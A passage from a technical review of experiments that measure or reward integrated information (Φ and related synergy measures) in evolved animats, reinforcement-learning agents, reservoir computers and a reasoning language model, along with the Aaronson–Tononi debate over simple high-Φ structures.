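Reinforcement learning allows studies of much larger networks and more varied tasks. Pigozzi and Levin trained agents in six environments, from balancing a pendulum to the survival game Crafter. In each environment, they used two training algorithms and two kinds of network, one with recurrent memory and one without. They ran every combination ten times for a million steps per run and collected 50,400 test episodes. They then calculated Φ_r, the synergy in the old state of the network, from the activity of 64 units.

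They mainly asked whether Φ_r changed in the direction of higher reward. They described the course of Φ_r by features such as its trend, spread and number of peaks, and compressed these into two dimensions. They then fitted a linear model that predicted reward from the two dimensions, which gave a direction of increasing reward. The alignment score is the cosine of the angle between this direction and the overall change in Φ_r's description from start to finish. It is 1 when the two directions are the same and −1 when they are opposite.

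| Environment | Alignment with reward |
|---|---:|
| Lunar lander | 1.00 |
| Pendulum | 0.99 |
| Two-legged walker in two dimensions | 0.86 |
| Four-legged ant | 0.49 |
| Two-legged walker in three dimensions | 0.35 |
| Crafter | −0.95 |

A high score does not mean that Φ_r increased. If reward is highest when Φ_r has few peaks, an agent whose Φ_r becomes smoother during training could score close to 1 even if its average Φ_r fell. Large scores are also fairly easy to get in two dimensions, where two random directions have a cosine above 0.7 or below −0.7 half the time. The scores for Φ_r were significantly higher than those from random projections, but not significantly different from those of ordinary measures such as entropy and autocorrelation. Alignment averaged over single steps was close to zero in every environment. Pigozzi and Levin suggest that Crafter's negative score may come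 from the time its agents spend exploring early on.

They also tested whether Φ_r could predict an agent's final reward, using only data from the first 20% of each run. In all six environments, a statistical model made better predictions from Φ_r than from any one of the five ordinary measures. Compared with all five together, Φ_r alone did worse in four environments, equally well in one and better in one. Adding Φ_r to the five improved the predictions in three environments and did not worsen them in the other three. Φ_r may therefore be a useful summary of a network's activity, with some information that the other measures lack. But the five measures did not include the reward the agent had already earned, which is the most obvious early sign of later success.

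### Higher scores before training

Pae (2026), in *Perspective Latents as an Architectural Condition for Causal Emergence*, compared trained networks with identical untrained ones, a comparison that alignment scores leave out. The agents occupied a 15 × 9 grid with three zones, where their observations were very noisy, moderately noisy or almost noise-free. They received no reward and learned mainly by predicting their next observation. Each had a fast layer for immediate perception and a slow recurrent layer that accumulated history.

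Pae trained 30 agents and recorded ten episodes from each. Almost all the Φ_r was in the slow layer, where it averaged 1.42, compared with 0.011 in the fast layer. Shuffling the time steps reduced the slow layer's value to 0.009, so the value depended on the order of the activity. In untrained agents, the slow layer averaged 2.98, about twice as high as after training, so random recurrent connections were enough to produce a high Φ_r.

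Learning also changed the makeup of the score. Downward causation (from the whole to its parts) fell from 3.41 to 1.22, while causal decoupling (from the whole to the whole) rose from −0.51 to 0.12. Pae's method allows negative values because it calculates each contribution separately at every time step. The third component, which comes from individual parts, was small before and after training.

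In a second test, the quietest and noisiest zones swapped noise levels partway through an episode. Decoupling hardly changed in trained agents, while downward causation fell by 0.23. In untrained agents, decoupling rose by 0.51 and downward causation fell by 1.36. Pae interprets this as a division of labour that develops with learning, in which one component stays stable and the other adapts to new conditions.

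That interpretation is tentative. The calculation reduces the slow layer's 12 units to two averages, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the layer's special design from those of recurrence in general. The shuffling test also cannot establish whether the units interact, because slow activity alone can create order in time. For example, if two independent signals each have a correlation of 0.9 with their own next value, their Φ_r is 1.20 bits under the minimum rule for redundancy, and shuffling would remove it. Pae plans further comparisons with signals that change equally slowly.

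### Why the findings point in different directions

The two kinds of racetrack study used the same measure, Φ_T, in very similar environments, but better prediction went with lower integration in the learning robots and with higher integration in the active inference agents. This is probably because the researchers measured different networks. In the learning robots, they measured two controller cells that were separate from the robots' model of the world, so the cells had little left to do once the model was accurate. In the active inference agents, they measured the model's own internal states, so any regularity the model learned about how the world changes could show up in Φ_T.

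The need for memory helps explain why the animats gave a different result from the robots. An animat in the maze had to remember the beacon, and one in the fourth block task had to combine three readings, whereas a robot on the racetrack could do well by reacting to its sensors. The correlations of 0.94 in the maze and 0.11 to 0.50 in the block tasks are not directly comparable. Edlund and colleagues included sensors and motors in the network they measured in the maze, while the structure of the brains in the block tasks meant that only hidden units could belong to a main complex. The maze correlation also compares separate populations at the end of evolution, while the block-task correlations follow changes within each lineage.

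How far integration can fall also depends on a network's initial connections. The animats in the block tasks began with no connections between units, so their Φ started at zero, its minimum. Pae's networks began fully connected, with random connection strengths, so their score had plenty of room to fall. The rise from zero in the animats may mean only that a working brain needs some connections.

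Pae contrasts the drop in Φ_r with the work of Pigozzi and Levin, which Pae summarizes as finding that Φ_r grows with training. The two results are compatible because Pigozzi and Levin's alignment scores do not measure the level of Φ_r. The agents also learned from different signals, one group from reward and the other mainly from prediction errors.

### Cutting the links

Most of these findings are correlations, and the experiments that did change something tested different questions. Albantakis and colleagues assigned harder tasks and showed that a need for memory can lead to more integration in small brains, but they did not show that integration itself improved performance. In Pae's comparison, training lowered Φ_r in one architecture, but learning to predict may not have been the cause, because the training also penalised rapid changes in the slow layer. Pigozzi and Levin say that their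 results cannot establish whether Φ_r drives learning.

In the closest thing to a direct test, Langer and Ay removed the connections between the two controller cells. Each cell could still respond to the sensors and to its own previous state, but Φ_T was zero by design. Among robots that had to learn an internal model, the average success rate was 15.21% with the connections and 8.01% without them. Robots that moved at random achieved 7.95%. One third of the connected robots passed the threshold for success, compared with about 2% of the others.

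Some form of integration clearly helped these robots learn. However, removing the connections also reduced the range of calculations the controller could perform, so the experiment does not show that a higher Φ_T would have been better. The controller was also unusually important in these robots because their internal model had no direct access to the sensors when it made a prediction, and had to rely on two controller cells to represent three on-off sensor variables. Robots that planned with recorded probabilities did not have this bottleneck, and their average success rate was almost the same with the connections (33.83%) as without them (33.69%).

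The few successful robots with disconnected cells had internal models that relied much more on information that action and controller state provided only in combination. These robots still had to combine information to learn, but they did so in the internal model, where Φ_T did not measure it.

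## Integration used as a training objective

In most experiments with agents, integration is a by-product of training. Langer and colleagues, for instance, trained agents to minimise free energy and then checked whether Φ had risen. A designer can instead make a measure of integration part of the reward. Unlike a correlation, this can show whether raising integration makes an agent better at a task or leads it to encode more about its surroundings.

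### A bonus for integrated brains

Schossau and colleagues tested this by evolving deterministic Markov brains on two tasks. In the first, the brain controlled an animat that had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Only about 10% of populations produce a perfect player on this task, and the others usually stall at about 80% of the maximum. In the second, a brain without a body had to produce an unpredictable string of zeros and ones, and its only input was a bit that alternated between 0 and 1 for 500 steps. They scored each string by compressing it and counting the symbols that remained, since a regular string compresses to very few.

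They calculated fitness as

fitness = 1.1^α × (1 + κ/κ_max),

where α is performance on the task, κ is a measure of the animat's brain and κ_max is the highest value that measure could take. Each extra correct block raises fitness by 10%. A brain with the maximum κ has double the fitness of one with a κ of zero, so the bonus can make up for about seven blocks at most.

The researchers tested eight measures one at a time, with 128 runs for each. Every run had a population of 100 and lasted 10,000 generations. The table shows how each bonus compared with selection for performance alone.

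| Measure rewarded | Block-catching | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Φ-atomic | Helped | Helped |
| R | Helped | Does not apply |
| Length of the genome | Helped | Helped |
| Diameter of the network | Helped | Helped |
| Sparseness of connections | Helped | Hurt |
| Density of connections | Hurt | Helped |
| Predictive information, I(S;S′) | Hurt | Hurt |
| Information from readings to next actions, I(S;A′) | Hurt | Hurt |

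R, the information that memory adds to the current readings, has no meaning in the random-number task because there is no environment to represent. The paper's results section reports that density hurt block-catching, but its conclusion lists density among the measures that generally helped in both tasks.

Schossau and colleagues attribute the benefit of Φ-atomic to its effect on mutations that are not yet useful. A mutation might link two memory cells that no motor responds to. The link does not change the animat's behaviour, so under ordinary selection it may disappear by chance. If the link raises Φ-atomic, the bonus helps it spread, and a later mutation can connect the cells to a motor.

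This explanation does not depend on anything special about integration. The bonuses for genome length and sparseness produced the best block-catchers, although genome length does not measure how information flows through the brain. Rewarding the network's diameter, the longest of the shortest paths between its nodes, also helped in both tasks. Schossau and colleagues recommend diameter over Φ-atomic and R because it takes much less computation.

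In their view, predictive information gave poor results because both versions of it tend to be high in agents that react directly to their sensors, while both tasks require memory. Zahedi, Martius and Ay also found no lasting advantage when they trained robots with a bonus for predictive information. In a later doctoral thesis, Kirkpatrick (2021) found both benefits and limitations in the bonus for R, and also tried rewarding brains for spreading their representations more widely over their nodes.

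### Selecting for integration alone

Schossau and colleagues repeated the experiment with selection for each measure alone, ignoring performance, to test whether the bonus had helped simply because brains with a high Φ-atomic or R already perform well. Each measure rose when they selected for it, but none substantially improved performance in the random-number task. Φ-atomic had a very small but detectable effect, perhaps because a brain needs some flow of information to score above zero and that flow has no particular direction. In their discussion, they do not identify any measure that produced good block-catchers by itself.

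Integration was therefore useful as an addition to a task, but hardly at all as a replacement for one.

The same control provides the most direct evidence on whether rewarding integration makes an agent encode its environment. In the block-catching world, selection for Φ-atomic raised R somewhat, and selection for R raised Φ-atomic. Schossau and colleagues suggest that forming representations requires the ability to integrate information, even if the animat never uses them. Alternatively, having more connections may raise both measures. A well-connected brain will keep traces of past readings for a few steps, useful or not, and its units will also affect one another. When selection also included performance, the researchers saw little sign that one measure drove another, except that density was linked to nearly all of them.

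Reservoir computers, in which a recurrent network feeds a simple output layer that learns the task, seem to give a more favourable result. Tolle, Luppi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics*, evolved such networks and found that predictive power and emergence were coupled in both directions. This does not contradict the animat control, because the output layer learns to predict regardless of the objective used to evolve the recurrent network, whereas an animat selected only for Φ-atomic has no part that learns the task.

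Selecting for integration may also make systems less stable. In *Evolving higher-order synergies reveals a trade-off between stability and information integration capacity*, Varley and Bongard (2024) evolved systems for synergy, for redundancy, or for a balance between integration and separate activity. The redundant systems were extremely stable but could integrate almost no information. The balanced systems could integrate more than the redundant ones and were more stable than those evolved for synergy. Maximizing synergy might therefore impair an agent that has to hold a memory steady while its sensors fluctuate.

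### Searching for networks with high Φ

Some researchers have used no task or environment. According to *Functional complexity emerging from anatomical constraints in the brain*, Tononi and Olaf Sporns started with random networks, rewired them slightly and kept those with the highest neural complexity, an earlier measure of the balance between separate and integrated activity. The networks became modular, like the long-range wiring of the cortex in cats and macaques.

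Garrido-Merchán and Sánchez-Cañizares (2022), in *Optimizing Integrated Information with a Prior Guided Random Search Algorithm*, searched directly for networks with high Φ, as defined in integrated information theory (IIT) 3.0. They calculated Φ with the software package PyPhi. Each candidate was a randomly chosen table of transition probabilities for two to five on-off units. The program looked for a state in which Φ had a valid value, recorded that value and gradually shifted its choices towards the network sizes that had scored best.

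In a search over all four sizes, the best network had a Φ of 3.17, compared with 2.08 for a search that did not adjust the sizes. Random networks averaged only about 0.05 with three units, between 0.14 and 0.18 with four, and 0.33 with five. But the program learned only how many units to use, and drew the rest of each network at random. Most of its advantage probably came from choosing larger networks, which tend to have a higher Φ, so the result is little help in identifying which wiring produces a high Φ.

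The search also could not be extended to many more units. The time needed to calculate Φ grows as n × 53ⁿ for n units, so adding a sixth unit to five multiplies it by about 64. Trying every possible state doubles that factor. The share of random candidates with no valid Φ also rose, from 73% with three units to 92% with five.

### Integration rewards for language models

In *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs* (2026), Akbari, Sameti and colleagues applied the idea to language models. These models have far too many units for any such calculation, so they calculated the measure from the text a model produced. Each token, a word or piece of a word, is represented inside the model by many numbers. They adjusted these representations in light of the prompt, compressed them to a few dimensions and turned each dimension into 0 or 1, depending on whether its value was above the mean. With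 three dimensions, every token becomes one of eight states. They then counted the transitions between neighbouring tokens to get a table of probabilities.

The researchers first trained a small model on school mathematics problems, rewarding it for correct answers and for the Φ of each token's state. Φ takes so much computation that they calculated it over only three units. Accuracy hardly changed. Answers became shorter in most settings, but rewarding accuracy alone shortened them more.

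The researchers therefore replaced Φ with intrinsic information, which leaves out the test for integration. For the effect of a state, it is

p log₂(p/p̄),

where p is the probability of the next state given the present one, and p̄ is its average probability over all possible present states. A similar term measures how well the present state specifies its cause. If eight states follow one another in a fixed cycle, p is 1 and p̄ is 1/8, so each state scores 3 bits for its effect. Three units that each keep their own value for ever also score 3 bits, although their Φ is zero. A model trained on this reward is under no pressure to integrate anything.

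In the main experiment, Akbari and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, on mathematics problems using this reward in addition to the accuracy reward. The table shows accuracy and average response length in tokens on three tests. The first, MATH-500, was close to the training material. The others were Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

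| Training | MATH-500 | Countdown | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 89%, 2,831 | 30%, 1,189 | 17%, 5,753 |
| Accuracy reward | 90%, 2,930 | 37%, 2,283 | 40%, 5,172 |
| Accuracy and intrinsic information, 4 units | 89%, 2,248 | 35%, 1,078 | 23%, 3,988 |
| Accuracy and intrinsic information, 5 units | 89%, 2,059 | 30%, 1,068 | 23%, 4,846 |

On MATH-500, the combined reward made answers up to 30% shorter than the accuracy reward did, and accuracy fell by only one point. The researchers emphasise that answers on GPQA were 31% shorter than the original model's. But on that test the combined reward lost most of the accuracy reward's gain, and its 23% accuracy is no better than guessing among four options.

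Akbari and colleagues think that answers became shorter because the reward favours tokens that are tightly constrained by their neighbours, which leaves less room for redundancy. Sampling error may also have contributed. A state that occurs only once in a text has only one successor, so its estimated p is 1, even if the model could easily have continued differently. This happens more often when texts are short and there are many states. In the preliminary tests, answers shortened by about 60% when each answer had its own table of transitions and by over 30% when answers to the same prompt shared one. When a whole batch shared a table, answers were no shorter than with the accuracy reward. Sampling error would produce this order, although the reward also adds up scores over tokens, which should favour longer answers.

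The reward measures a statistic of the text as the model represents it, not the model's causal structure. If a person typed the same answer to the same prompt and the model read it, the calculation would give the same result. The units are summaries of the representations, not separate parts of a mechanism, and the researchers assume that all the units are connected. The next token also depends on all the preceding text, whereas the table uses only the latest state. PyPhi's creators, whom Garrido-Merchán and Sánchez-Cañizares quote, warn that its assumptions may fail for tables derived from observed time series, such as recordings of brain activity. A sequence of tokens is also an observed time series.

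Akbari and colleagues say that a high score would not imply that a model is conscious. According to *Consciousness*, integrated information theory implies that digital computers would experience next to nothing even if they behaved exactly as people do, because the theory is concerned with the physical hardware. On that view, changing a model's text could make little difference to how much it experiences.

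### High Φ from simple structures

Φ might not be a good objective even if it were calculated exactly on the right variables, because very simple systems can have an enormous Φ. Scott Aaronson made this argument in 2014, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*. He used a simplified Φ that divides a system into two groups, A and B. It measures how much B's next state varies when A's present state is random and B's is fixed, then adds the same measurement with A and B swapped.

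His example is a system that multiplies a list of n numbers by a fixed Vandermonde matrix, which evaluates a polynomial at n points. Every group of outputs then depends as strongly as possible on every group of inputs. Error-correcting codes in CDs and DVDs use this property to recover damaged data. A slightly modified version of the system has a Φ equal to half the information it can hold. With about 10¹⁴ numbers, its Φ would exceed any plausible value for the human brain.

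Aaronson adds that simple logic gates wired as an expander graph, in which any group of gates connects to many others, integrate information nearly as well with only about three wires each. He grants that the brain might be an expander, but says that being an expander does not make something a brain. High integration is also not a sign of difficult computation. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that functions with this property would need large circuits, but he later disproved this by finding small circuits that have it.

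Tononi replied with a 14-page essay, which Aaronson summarises and answers in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi accepted the conclusion and argued that a flat square grid of exclusive-or gates would also be conscious if it were large enough. The grid's Φ grows roughly as the square root of the number of gates, because a straight cut through the middle severs about that many links. A million gates would give a Φ of about 1,000, whereas the Φ of a single line of gates stays close to zero whatever its length.

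Pruss (2024), in *A bit more fun with Integrated Information Theory*, notes that the result holds even when every gate in the grid is at 0 and nothing changes. The predictive information of such a grid, calculated from its observed states, is zero. Φ is still high because it also depends on what the gates would do in states they never enter.

Tononi argues that common sense is a poor guide to consciousness, as it once was to whether the sun goes round the earth. He thinks a theory should instead explain facts about the brain, such as why removing the cerebellum hardly affects consciousness even though the cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons and the cortex has 16 billion. He also argues that looking at a blank wall is a rich experience, full of relations between places, and that a grid has the causal structure to support such an experience.

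Aaronson answers that people have to start from clear cases to know what a word means, much as they would reject a thermometer that showed boiling water as colder than ice. He also sees a double standard. If common sense cannot show that a grid is unconscious, it cannot show that the cerebellum is either, so the theory gets no credit for predicting that the cerebellum is unconscious. This seems to me the stronger point, because the cerebellum cannot report an experience of its own any more than a grid can.

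Both sides accept that an optimiser with enough units and no other goal could get an extremely high Φ by building a grid or an expander, neither of which could catch a block or find food. For choosing an objective, this matters more than their disagreement. If Tononi is right, the optimiser might produce an experience, but still not a capable agent. Schossau and colleagues' animats avoided this problem because performance dominated their fitness and the bonus had an upper limit.

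### Obstacles to optimising Φ

Training requires many more calculations than a single measurement. In the animat experiment, one bonus in one task required 128 million evaluations (100 brains × 10,000 generations × 128 runs). At one second each, these would take about four years on a single processor. Schossau and colleagues calculate that a search over every partition of a nematode worm's 302 neurons would cover about 4.8 × 10⁴⁵⁷ possibilities. Exact calculation is infeasible for larger biological systems, so *Upper bounds for integrated information* instead derives how fast several of the quantities grow with the number of units.

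The rule for choosing a partition can reward a system for integrating less. In Aaronson's original system of n numbers, all cuts tie once the loss is divided by the size of the smaller part, so Φ has no definite value. With 100 numbers, the tied cuts give values of Φ from 2 to 100 times the information in one number. Aaronson broke the tie by making half of the outputs duplicates of the other half. This halved the flow across the middle cut, but it also made the rule clearly select that cut, and Φ became 50 times the information in one number. An optimiser could make the same change to raise its score above the lowest of the tied values.

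Such rules also make Φ hard to increase in small steps. Garrido-Merchán and Sánchez-Cañizares rejected Bayesian optimisation, a standard method for functions that take a lot of computation, because changing a single entry in a network's table can leave Φ without a valid value. In scans outwards from 400 random networks, He and colleagues found 849 places where system phi jumps, nearly always by between 25% and 100%. Gradients do not predict these jumps.

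Evolution and reinforcement learning do not need a gradient, since they use only a score for each candidate. Smoother measures may have a usable gradient. Varley and Bongard (2026), in *From description to design*, turned descriptive statistics of complex systems into training objectives and used gradient descent to produce synergy and integrated information in coupled oscillators. The lack of a usable gradient is therefore mainly a difficulty for the Φ of integrated information theory itself.

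Approximations are easier to calculate but also easier to exploit. An optimiser could raise Φ-atomic just by wiring every unit to the same noisy sensor. It could also exploit estimation errors. He and colleagues fitted model networks to about 262,000 observed transitions, and the models predicted behaviour almost perfectly. Even so, for 1% of them, the system phi value was off by more than 20%. That is a small risk for someone measuring one network, but an optimiser that compares thousands of candidates will tend to select the overestimates.

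One safeguard is to check the winning network with a measure that was not used to train it, such as Φ_T when the units share a noisy sensor.
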